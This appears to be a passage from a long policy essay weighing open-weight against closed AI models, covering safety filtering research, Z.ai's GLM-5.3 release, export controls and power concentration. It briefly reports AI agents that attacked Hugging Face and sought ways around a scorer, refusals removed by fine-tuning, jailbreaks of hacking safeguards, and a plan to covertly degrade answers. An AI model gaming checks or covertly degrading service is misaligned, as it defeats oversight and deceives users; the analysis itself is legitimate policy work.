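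Those services let researchers see that a model had changed, but not what had changed inside it. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in open-weight models with as few as 500 million weights, small enough for a laptop, and could then study the cause directly. Studying the cause didn't require the newest model, though it took a large closed one to reveal the effect.

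Repeatable experiments need a model that stays the same. When Google apparently added or tightened a filter on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a researcher comparing prompts might have mistaken the change for an effect of the wording. Researchers who download the weights avoid this problem. A closed developer could largely avoid it too by keeping a dated version of the whole service available, but it can still retire that version at any time.

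### What closed developers let outsiders examine

An ordinary customer of a closed model can send prompts, read the replies and sometimes fine-tune the model, but can't see its activations. The provider may also suspend a customer whose safety test looks like an attack. Registering for a restricted programme helps defenders who need a capable model, but it doesn't let researchers examine the model's internals.

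Closed developers can choose to grant deeper access. A few outside evaluators now work inside the laboratories, and after investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR disagreed with OpenAI about what the agents were looking for. This did not require publishing the research model's weights, but OpenAI decided whom to invite. With open weights, anyone who distrusts Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 can download the model and test it. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as a release that let independent researchers study a model near the frontier.

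### How much depends on the newest weights?

The benefits of an open-weight release, like its risks, should be judged by what it adds to the models already available. The weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are public and will stay public, so the next release helps only with work that those models can't do. Often a closed model could do that work instead.

| Task | Older or smaller open-weight model | Vetted access to a closed model |
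|---|---|---|
| Study how refusals work | Usually enough | Only if the developer shares the model's internals |
| Repeat an experiment exactly | Enough | Only while the developer keeps that version |
| Check one's own code for common flaws | Often enough | Enough, and may find more |
| Analyse confidential attack logs | Enough if it is capable | Only if the logs may leave the organisation |
| Find difficult flaws before attackers do | Probably not enough | Enough, and currently the better choice |
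| Study behaviour found only in the strongest models | Not enough | Enough for testing, but not for looking inside |

A defender doesn't always need the newest or best model, especially for checking code that nobody has examined before. According to Upwind's *For the first time in 30 years*, researchers at AISLE used much smaller open-weight models to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries, including a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. However, Upwind is a security vendor, and a flaw is easier to find after someone else has announced it.

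Frontier open weights matter most for studying behaviour that weaker models don't show. The agents that organised the attack on Hugging Face could plan, exchange messages and look for ways around a scorer, and researchers probably couldn't learn much about those abilities from a model with 500 million weights. Even the best open-weight model won't show some new behaviour, because it trails the closed models by months. Frontier models are also expensive to run, and fine-tuning them takes more hardware than running them, so many university groups would keep using smaller models even if every company published the weights of its best model.

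## Can open-weight models be made safer before release?

Developers of open-weight models have to do most of their safety work before release, because afterwards they can't recall the weights or install filters on other people's machines. They can try to build a model that lacks dangerous knowledge or is hard to tamper with, and they can delay release while people test it. Governments can require some of these measures, at least from developers they have power over.

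### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning removes refusals so easily partly because the weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer. Developers can avoid this problem by filtering the training data. Before training, they find and delete documents on, say, making viruses more dangerous, so that the model never learns what they contain.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some were trained on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. One version of the filter used a list of specialist terms to flag documents, then a small classifier to select which of those to delete. They put the computing needed for filtering at less than 1% of that used for training.

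The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times what earlier defences added after training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, although the filter also deleted many harmless documents.

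Three hundred million tokens is more than 2,000 books' worth of text, so an attacker would need a large specialist library. The computing, however, would cost only tens of dollars. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, or roughly 1.2 × 10^19 for the whole attack, which would take about nine hours on one rented Nvidia H100 chip. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with over a million dollars.

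An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool, so a user can attach a paper on viruses that was missing from the training data. Filtering therefore helps most against novices who don't know which papers to look for.

Results from other models are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite further experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, but also report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers rarely disclose how much text they deleted, so it's hard to tell whether OpenAI's filter was poor or the method works less well on stronger models. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that get through, and can sometimes infer facts that no single document states. A developer might notice only at the end of a long training run, and would then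 have to start again. In 2026 Casper and colleagues still listed filtering at scale as an open problem. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. (The version with 320 billion is its smaller sibling, GLM-5.3 Flash.)

### Making the weights harder to change

Another approach is to let the model learn everything and then train it to resist tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues did this by simulating many attacks. For each one, they fine-tuned a copy of the model as an attacker would, measured how much dangerous ability came back, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. At the same time, they trained the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

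The resulting safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in the researchers' tests. But later that year Qi and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could defeat defences that had looked strong. Defenders have to prepare for attacks before release, while an attacker can keep trying new settings on a private copy indefinitely.

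In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel mention another criticism, that these methods can weaken useful abilities. They think it's too early to abandon the methods and want developers to invest more in them. That seems reasonable for research, but it would be rash to release a dangerous model today because of a defence that has survived only its inventors' attacks.

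Modular training is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to weights the developer can remove. Normally, every document can change weights throughout the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov and colleagues reserved some of the weights for one subject and let documents labelled with that subject change only those weights. After training, they deleted the reserved weights.

The method was tested on a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. When some of the labels were wrong, it balanced forgetting biology against keeping other knowledge better than filtering did. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the biology knowledge as with an older method that tries to erase knowledge after training. But the older method is easy to undo, so seven times as many steps may still be few.

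The approach is attractive in practice because one training run could produce two models. A company could keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted virologists and publish the other. But nobody has shown that this works on a model as large as GLM-5.3, and a user could still supply the missing biology in the prompt.

### Why hacking skills are harder to remove

Much of the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is specialised, and most people would never notice if a model lacked it. But in programming, a model has to recognise how somebody could break into a website's login form to check whether the form is safe. Without that knowledge, it would be worse at writing secure software, which millions of people want it to do, and no use to a security team like Hugging Face's. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined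 as attack and defence.

Training can also improve a model's dangerous skills more than its developer intends. Z.ai's download page for its model GLM-5.3, titled *GLM-5.3*, says the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from later training. In that training, the model attempted tasks in simulated workspaces and was rewarded for succeeding. Z.ai wanted it to get better at finding security flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended.

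So the model gained much of its hacking skill from practice, which filtering the original training text would have done little to prevent. Z.ai could have left out the security exercises, but it is unclear how much skill the model would still have picked up from ordinary programming tasks.

### What Z.ai's delay changed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and API. Baptista and Chen reported that the company reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, starting with a small group of security partners. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

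Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said that Z.ai was, as far as he knew, the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of open weights. Concordia has worked with Z.ai on safety policy, so Wagner isn't fully independent, but the delay seems to have set a useful precedent.

Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. They included the trained refusals but none of the other safeguards the company had described. The division between ordinary and verified users therefore lasted two weeks. After that, anyone with suitable hardware could use the model for hacking without applying to Z.ai. Axios notes that the company had acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the published model.

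KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, says outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai's download page compares the model's scores on 16 tests of ability, but includes no results from the safety review or description of what Z.ai changed. The refusals can't have become very strong, since Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple methods and Irregular encountered none.

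Z.ai changed the licence to require companies that sell access to AI models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review, designed by Z.ai, before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This could help, because most people who use a model this large will use it through a host. But the requirement applies to the biggest cloud companies, which already have security departments, and not to the small, careless hosts that an attacker would prefer.

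Two weeks also gave defenders little time. If they fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, as in the earlier example, they fix about 8% in two weeks. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model during this period. That probably helped some maintainers, but they would still have needed time to write and distribute fixes.

Even government testers would have struggled to finish in time. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, the previous model, 22 days after that model's release, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after the weights came out. If CAISI had found something alarming in either model, Z.ai could no longer have acted on it.

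### When a delay is worth having

Delayed release works best when the developer first offers the model through its own service, watches what people do with it, and is prepared to withhold the weights. During the hosted period, the developer can discover kinds of misuse that the testers didn't think of. It learns less about what happens after tampering, because customers usually can't alter the weights.

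OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and, unlike Z.ai, published detailed results. Petropoulos and colleagues object that the company used its own standards without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, with no comparable evaluations. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed have also appeared, a possibility OpenAI had accounted for in its tests.

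Z.ai has since set out a stricter principle with Concordia AI in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that warn of them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should trigger concern at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't rely on monitoring or restricted access to contain misuse after release. An open-weight model could therefore trigger concern when a closed model with equal hacking skill would not.

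They also recommend judging a release by who might misuse the model, where people will run it and how well society could cope, as well as by what the model can do. At the frontier, they expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because the largest models need expensive hardware. But compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely, may lower that barrier. Unsloth, a software company, was offering them for GLM-5.3 on the day the model came out. At full precision the model takes up 1,508 gigabytes, but KIberblick reports that one compressed version takes 467 and would just fit on an Apple desktop costing a little over €10,000. That version would be slower and somewhat less accurate than the original, but many criminal groups could afford the computer.

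By the framework's reasoning, GLM-5.3's release is hard to defend unless Z.ai has reassuring test results that it hasn't published.

### Rules and borders

No law can recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that attackers already have, so rules on open weights mainly affect unreleased models. How much these rules affect them depends on where the developer is based.

| Rule | What it could stop | What developers elsewhere could still do |
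|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests before release | A domestic release that fails them | Publish without testing, and perhaps lose some customers |
| EU AI Act | Supply within the EU of a model that breaks the law | Publish from outside the EU |
| US ban on Chinese models | Use by law-abiding American companies and hosts | Publish, and serve everyone else |
| US controls on exporting models | Foreign access to American closed models | Publish a rival model |
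| US controls on exporting chips | Some training and hosting abroad | Get more from the chips they have |
| Chinese limits on releases | Publication by Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek | Publish from America or Europe |

An advantage of compulsory testing is that it measures what a model can do, regardless of who made it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that their developers should be required to reduce foreseeable risks, as closed developers must.

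If a closed model failed the test, its developer could add a filter and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to change the model itself or keep it private. This favours closed developers but seems fair, because a filter would protect people from misuse of the closed model and not of the open-weight one. The testers would also need to fine-tune the open-weight model first, as OpenAI did, or they would be measuring refusals that an attacker can remove. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users. This would keep much of the research value, but it would no longer be an open release.

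The EU AI Act excuses developers of openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation, unless a model poses what the law calls "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

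The threshold of 10^25 training calculations is a crude measure of danger. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights for each token. At six calculations per weight for each token, a similar model would reach the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Until the Commission noticed, a developer that trains efficiently could therefore build a capable model and stay below the threshold.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that it recommends core safety measures before release for both open and closed models. Because open weights are difficult to monitor afterwards, its guidance for their developers focuses on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code. The Act also covers foreign developers that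 supply models in the EU, but a Chinese company with no European business has little reason to fear a fine.

In the United States, the discussion has been as much about trade as about safety. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP" and describes the plausible case for restrictions as a trade argument.

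A ban designed for that purpose would be a poor safety measure because it would cover a harmless Chinese translation model and miss a dangerous American one. An attacker in Zhuhai would ignore it, and Hugging Face would have had to investigate its break-in without GLM-5.2. Just Security shares Hedlin's worry that shutting down American open-weight development would lead users to move to Chinese models, and doubts that a shutdown would slow Chinese progress.

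Export controls work much better on closed models than on open-weight ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, citing a possible jailbreak of the models' hacking safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one.

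Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order and advertised that anyone, anywhere could run it. The timing was good marketing, but the order didn't necessarily cause the release, since Z.ai must have trained the model well before. Still, such an order can achieve little on its own when a comparable foreign model is about to appear. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that an earlier American rule, from January 2025, covered some closed weights and exempted all published ones. The Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later.

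Chips are easier to control than files because somebody has to manufacture and ship them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but says they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing strong open-weight models, partly because developers can make training and inference more efficient. The controls may also encourage open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese start-ups short of chips find it hard to serve customers while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models for customers.

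China's government is the only one that could directly stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing their models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as permission to publish regardless of risk. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in that speech, and concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance these goals with openness. China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models, but according to Özcan and colleagues they focus on matters such as content control and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities.

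Webster infers that Chinese officials didn't consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The models give China influence abroad and help its start-ups attract investors and staff. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the models have some political censorship trained into their weights. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason, because a bank in Shanghai is as exposed to attacks using a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 as one in New York.

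## Do open weights spread power or only move it?

People who worry that AI concentrates power can mean several things. A company with few competitors can overcharge its customers. It can also refuse to serve them, or a government can order it to. The company also decides what its models will and won't say. A company, an army or a president with sole control of the strongest system might use it to dominate everyone else.

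Publishing weights helps much more with some of these problems than with others. A downloaded copy of GLM keeps working if Z.ai goes bankrupt, but it doesn't stop an army from building a better model in secret.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026 is mainly about economic power, with only a small part given to its argument about hackers. The signatories say that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own. They expect competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to lower prices, and they want customers to be able to leave a supplier without losing what they have built.

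They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". If thousands of businesses use one service and it breaks, they all have the problem at once, and outsiders may be unable to tell what went wrong. Self-hosting removes the shared server, but thousands of copies of one model still share its faults. If every hospital in a country ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 and the weights contained a backdoor, they would all have it. To avoid that, the hospitals would have to use different models, whether open or closed.

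The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Mistral. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft put the number at more than 270 the next day. By then Amazon, Google and OpenAI had signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined. The signatures show that many companies want open weights, and some of them would profit from cheap models, but they aren't evidence that the letter's arguments are right.

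In the reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and his main example is biology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledges that banning Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but says this was never his goal.

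Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than America's. It could then gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more thoroughly than before. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He would rather keep advanced chips from such governments, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. He adds that the tests would work only if they were global, so even China would need to take part.

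The letter is mostly about businesses that depend on a few suppliers, while Amodei mostly fears a state with a weapon nobody else has. Both worries can be justified, but Amodei doesn't discuss what might happen if an American company or president had the strongest model, which is an odd gap in a reply to a letter about concentrated power.

### Prices and customers

Only the developer of a closed model decides who sells access to it. If the weights are public and the licence allows it, any company with enough chips can offer the same model, and one that charges too much will lose customers to a cheaper competitor.

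In June 2026 Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API* adds the two prices to get $5.80, compared with $35 for GPT-5.5. The comparison is crude because few jobs use equal amounts of input and output, and the cheaper model may need more tokens or attempts. Even so, GLM-5.2 could use several times as many tokens and still cost less.

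Public weights don't guarantee a low price, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs as much as some closed models, and Moonshot's licence limits how far larger hosts can undercut that price.

Open weights restrain closed developers' prices only for work that open-weight models do well. A company can switch to the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro for routine office work, but for very long tasks, where closed models are far ahead, it can only switch to another closed developer. Axios reports that business customers kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite a backlash over cost, and the lack of an open-weight alternative for such tasks may be why.

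### Who owns the chips?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argued in *Nature* that publishing a model leaves the chips, data and means of distribution in the hands of a few large companies. In *Dismantling AI capitalism*, Verdegem (2022) attributed the power of big technology companies to their control of data, skilled staff and computing.

GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, shows how much hardware it can take to run a model that is free to download. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5*, lists 744 billion weights, of which the model uses 40 billion for each token. Those 40 billion vary from token to token, so the chips normally have to hold all 744 billion in memory.

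744 billion weights × 1 byte = 744 gigabytes

744 ÷ 80 = 9.3

So the model needs at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, or 19 if each weight takes two bytes. The chips also need working memory for the text they are processing. Servers of this kind usually have eight chips, and vLLM's *GLM-5*, a guide to running the model, gives a sample command that splits it across 16 chips in two servers.

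Newer chips have more memory. The cloud company Vultr ran the one-byte version on eight Nvidia B200 chips, which left working memory for 691,392 tokens. That is enough for six people to each have a 100,000-token document open. A large hospital could afford such a machine, but a village school could not.

Most organisations will therefore rent, often from a company that also sells closed models. A 2024 Chatham House essay noted that customers of AI services usually pay one of several providers and, through it, an even smaller set of cloud companies. Amazon earns money whether a customer uses Ergo or Fable 5 on its cloud. Microsoft, one of the letter's first signatories, also sold access to Fable 5 through its cloud, so Tom's Hardware was not quite right when it wrote that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

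Open weights move some power from model developers to cloud companies and chipmakers. Customers also gain some, because they can change hosts, but switching doesn't help much if all the hosts buy their chips from Nvidia.

Training a new model costs far more than running an existing one. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Open weights therefore let many more people use a strong model than build the next one. The letter's signatories seem to accept this, since they also ask the government to expand access to computing and pay for shared datasets.

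### The June 2026 cut-off

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covered even the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

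The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners could still download nearly all the hacking ability that the order denied them. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and wanted its models back on sale, so it is not a neutral source.

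On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) counts 18 days between the shutdown and the lifting of the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government kept the right to reimpose the limits.

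Customers had little warning that the law could work this way. For years the department had advised companies that using software over the internet didn't count as exporting it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends private letters about chip sales to particular buyers, but had never used one this broadly. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond the government's powers.

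The Next Web (2026) reported that the EU negotiated with the White House, not Anthropic, to regain access. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch" and compares it with Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019. The council warns that putting American companies' servers in France wouldn't prevent another cut-off.

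Open weights would have helped some customers more than others, depending on where they ran the model:

| How a French company gets its model | Who could cut it off | What it could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 from Anthropic | Anthropic or the US government | Switch to a different model |
| GLM-5 from an American host | The host or the US government | Move GLM-5 to another host |
| GLM-5 from a French host | The host or the French government | Move GLM-5 to another host |
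| GLM-5 on its own chips | The French government, by banning its use | Keep running it, unless the law forbids this |

The US government could still make it harder for the company in the last row to buy replacement chips, but the model wouldn't suddenly stop working.

A company that gets this protection by using only open-weight models has to work all year with something weaker than the best closed model. Fable 5's customers had to use the next best model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, for only 18 days. Using only open-weight models would therefore be a poor choice for many companies. It makes more sense to use a closed model for daily work and keep a tested open-weight one ready, provided that the company has also arranged the chips to run it. After a cut-off, thousands of other customers might try to rent the same chips.

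### What models say

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to Anthropic's abandoned plan to covertly give worse answers to people who seemed to be building rival models. He thinks the deeper problem is that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

The owner of a self-hosted model makes that decision, which is especially useful to people whom large companies have little commercial reason to serve. Chatham House gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that uses open-source technology to preserve its language and knowledge. BLOOM, an open model that more than 1,000 researchers helped build in 2022, works in 46 languages.

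But most organisations will probably leave a model's opinions mostly unchanged. Suppose a newspaper in Nairobi puts an assistant based on Moonshot's Kimi on its website. Its readers get Moonshot's default answers, including any political censorship the company trained into the weights. The editors might notice if the assistant refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but they are much less likely to notice if it slightly favours one side when describing a trade dispute.

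If they do notice, they can retrain the model or replace it, whereas users of a closed model can only complain or leave. The readers can't retrain it, so for them the newspaper has taken over some of Moonshot's power. That may be an improvement if readers have several newspapers to choose from.

### If the strongest models stay private

In the Journal of Democracy essay, open weights are a tool for activists against authoritarian governments. A dissident group that runs its own model doesn't have to send its plans to a company, and no official can order a provider to close its account. If a government cut off access to closed models, open weights could also help a newspaper search leaked documents or a parliament check a minister's figures.

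These benefits are real, but they offer little protection against a government or company with far stronger AI. The activists would have an older model, and the gap could widen quickly if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a laboratory uses a new model privately for two months before releasing it, and open-weight developers catch up three months after the release. If the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every five months, the laboratory's private model can handle tasks twice as long as the activists' model can. If it doubles every month, the same five-month delay means tasks 32 times as long. Both doubling times are invented, but the three-month lag after release is close to the current one.

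A government and a newspaper with the same weights would still have unequal power if the government had more chips. At ten chips per copy, a government with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 copies of GLM-5, while a newspaper with ten chips could run one. The government could use its copies to read everyone's messages. The newspaper's copy could help a reporter a great deal, but it couldn't monitor the government on anything like that scale.

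A developer that publishes its model's weights also loses the ability to deny the model to an army or a police force. The US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in early 2026 after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, Bove writes. Moonshot couldn't enforce such a refusal once Kimi's weights were public. It could prohibit such uses in the licence, but the threat of a lawsuit from Moonshot is unlikely to deter an intelligence agency.

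A company's refusal is a fragile check, however. The Pentagon can look for a more willing supplier, and Bove points out that Anthropic had strong reasons to make peace with the administration before selling shares to the public. Just Security mentions speculation that the June order was punishment for the Pentagon dispute, but nobody has shown this to be true.

The American government is getting the strongest models before most people do. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and Anthropic has promised early access for models that advance abilities relevant to national security. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, at the government's request. Early testing is sensible if a model might be dangerous, and Amodei wants it to be compulsory.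 But early access also lets officials use a model before most people can, so it needs rules about what they may use it for. Publishing the weights of older models can't substitute for those rules.

Amodei's example of a secret Chinese military model is a good objection to relying on open weights as a defence against tyranny, but a poor objection to publishing them, since the secret model would be just as dangerous if every other developer kept its models closed. His preferred remedy, keeping chips from authoritarian governments, would leave much of the world's computing power with American companies and their government. Anyone who fears a seizure of power in Washington as well as in Beijing will want courts, legislatures and outside inspectors to have some control over those chips too.

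### Depending on a few releases

A company that builds its products on Kimi or GLM depends on Moonshot or Z.ai for new models. The developer can't take back weights it has already released, but it can stop publishing new ones. Mistral started as an open-source laboratory in 2023. Its customers had little say when it kept its Mistral Large model closed early the next year, or when it released the weights of Large 4 in 2026.

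How much this matters depends on the work. If Z.ai published nothing after GLM-5.3, a hospital could keep using it for years to summarise letters. A security team would need a newer model much sooner, because attackers would have newer tools. Both would have months to plan, unlike Fable 5's customers.

In November 2025 The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted about 20 laboratories in each of the US and China that released good ones. The American models were often smaller and had stricter licences. There is much less choice among the most capable open models. In late 2026 Moonshot was still the only laboratory whose open models were as little as three months behind closed ones.

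Governments can also interfere with this supply. Washington could ban the use of Chinese models, or Beijing could stop their release. A European company that switches from Claude to Kimi to escape American control therefore becomes partly dependent on decisions in China. The French council considers over-reliance on either country's models a serious vulnerability.

Open-weight models may depend on the closed ones they are supposed to replace. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, and the French council thinks Chinese laboratories almost certainly used it to close much of the gap. If they are right, cutting those laboratories off from Claude and ChatGPT would slow the open-weight alternatives. Nobody outside the companies knows by how much, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim.

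Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing, paid for by governments and philanthropists, but admits that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest laboratories. The French council similarly wants Europe to reserve part of its public supercomputers, such as Jupiter in Germany, for developing advanced models. It warns that new data centres in France won't achieve this if American technology companies get most of the computing power.

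## Do commercial incentives make either kind of developer more careful?

A business that builds on Claude or GLM has to accept whatever Anthropic or Z.ai finds profitable. People who prefer closed models often argue that a developer with paying customers and a reputation will protect both, while critics expect it to protect its revenue. Both groups can be right, because some safeguards help sales and others hurt them badly.

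### Who pays when a model does harm?

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models, through subscriptions and charges per token. They can spend part of that income on filters and monitoring staff. If a model causes a scandal, customers may leave and victims may sue. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. These cases appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

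Developers of open-weight models earn money less directly. Some sell hosted access to the same model, and others want to sell chips or cloud computing to the people who run it. A start-up may want enough users to impress investors. If a criminal downloads the model and uses it to rob a hospital, the developer receives no payment for that use and rarely has to pay for the damage.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a month of extra safety work would prevent $100 million of harm. The work costs $5 million, and the developer loses some sales by delaying the model's release.

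| | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm it would pay for | 10% | 1% |
| What it saves by preventing the harm | $10 million | $1 million |
| Does the work if there is no delay ($5 million)? | Yes | No |
| Sales lost through a month's delay | $50 million | $2 million |
| Does the work if it means a delay? | No | No |

Commercial incentives make the closed developer more careful than the open-weight developer when safety measures let it keep selling. When safety requires delaying a release, its larger sales give it a reason to hurry, even though the public would benefit from a delay by either kind of developer. We should therefore expect successful closed developers to be better at filters and account bans than at postponing releases.

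Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights fits this pattern, because the company kept selling hosted access during the delay and had no competing hosts. The precaution may still have been sincere, but it probably cost Z.ai little money.

Fear of scandal didn't make xAI careful. In January 2026 its Grok image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on X. Researchers estimated that it made about three million in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 depicting children. According to sources the Future of Life Institute collected, xAI first blamed users and didn't announce restrictions until 15 January. People could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI controlled the model throughout and could have stopped it from producing these images much sooner.

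OpenAI's monitoring flagged the conversations of a user in Canada, and twelve employees reportedly saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended telling the police. The company judged that there was no credible or imminent plan, and it banned the account without contacting the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police. If the user had been running a downloaded model, nobody at a company would have seen the conversations, but OpenAI did see them and still had to decide whether to act.

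### Positions that suit the business

The companies' positions on open weights mostly match what they sell.

| Company | What it mainly sells | What it has said or done about open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Campaigned for them |
| Meta | Advertising | Published Llama, kept Muse Spark closed at first, then opened it |
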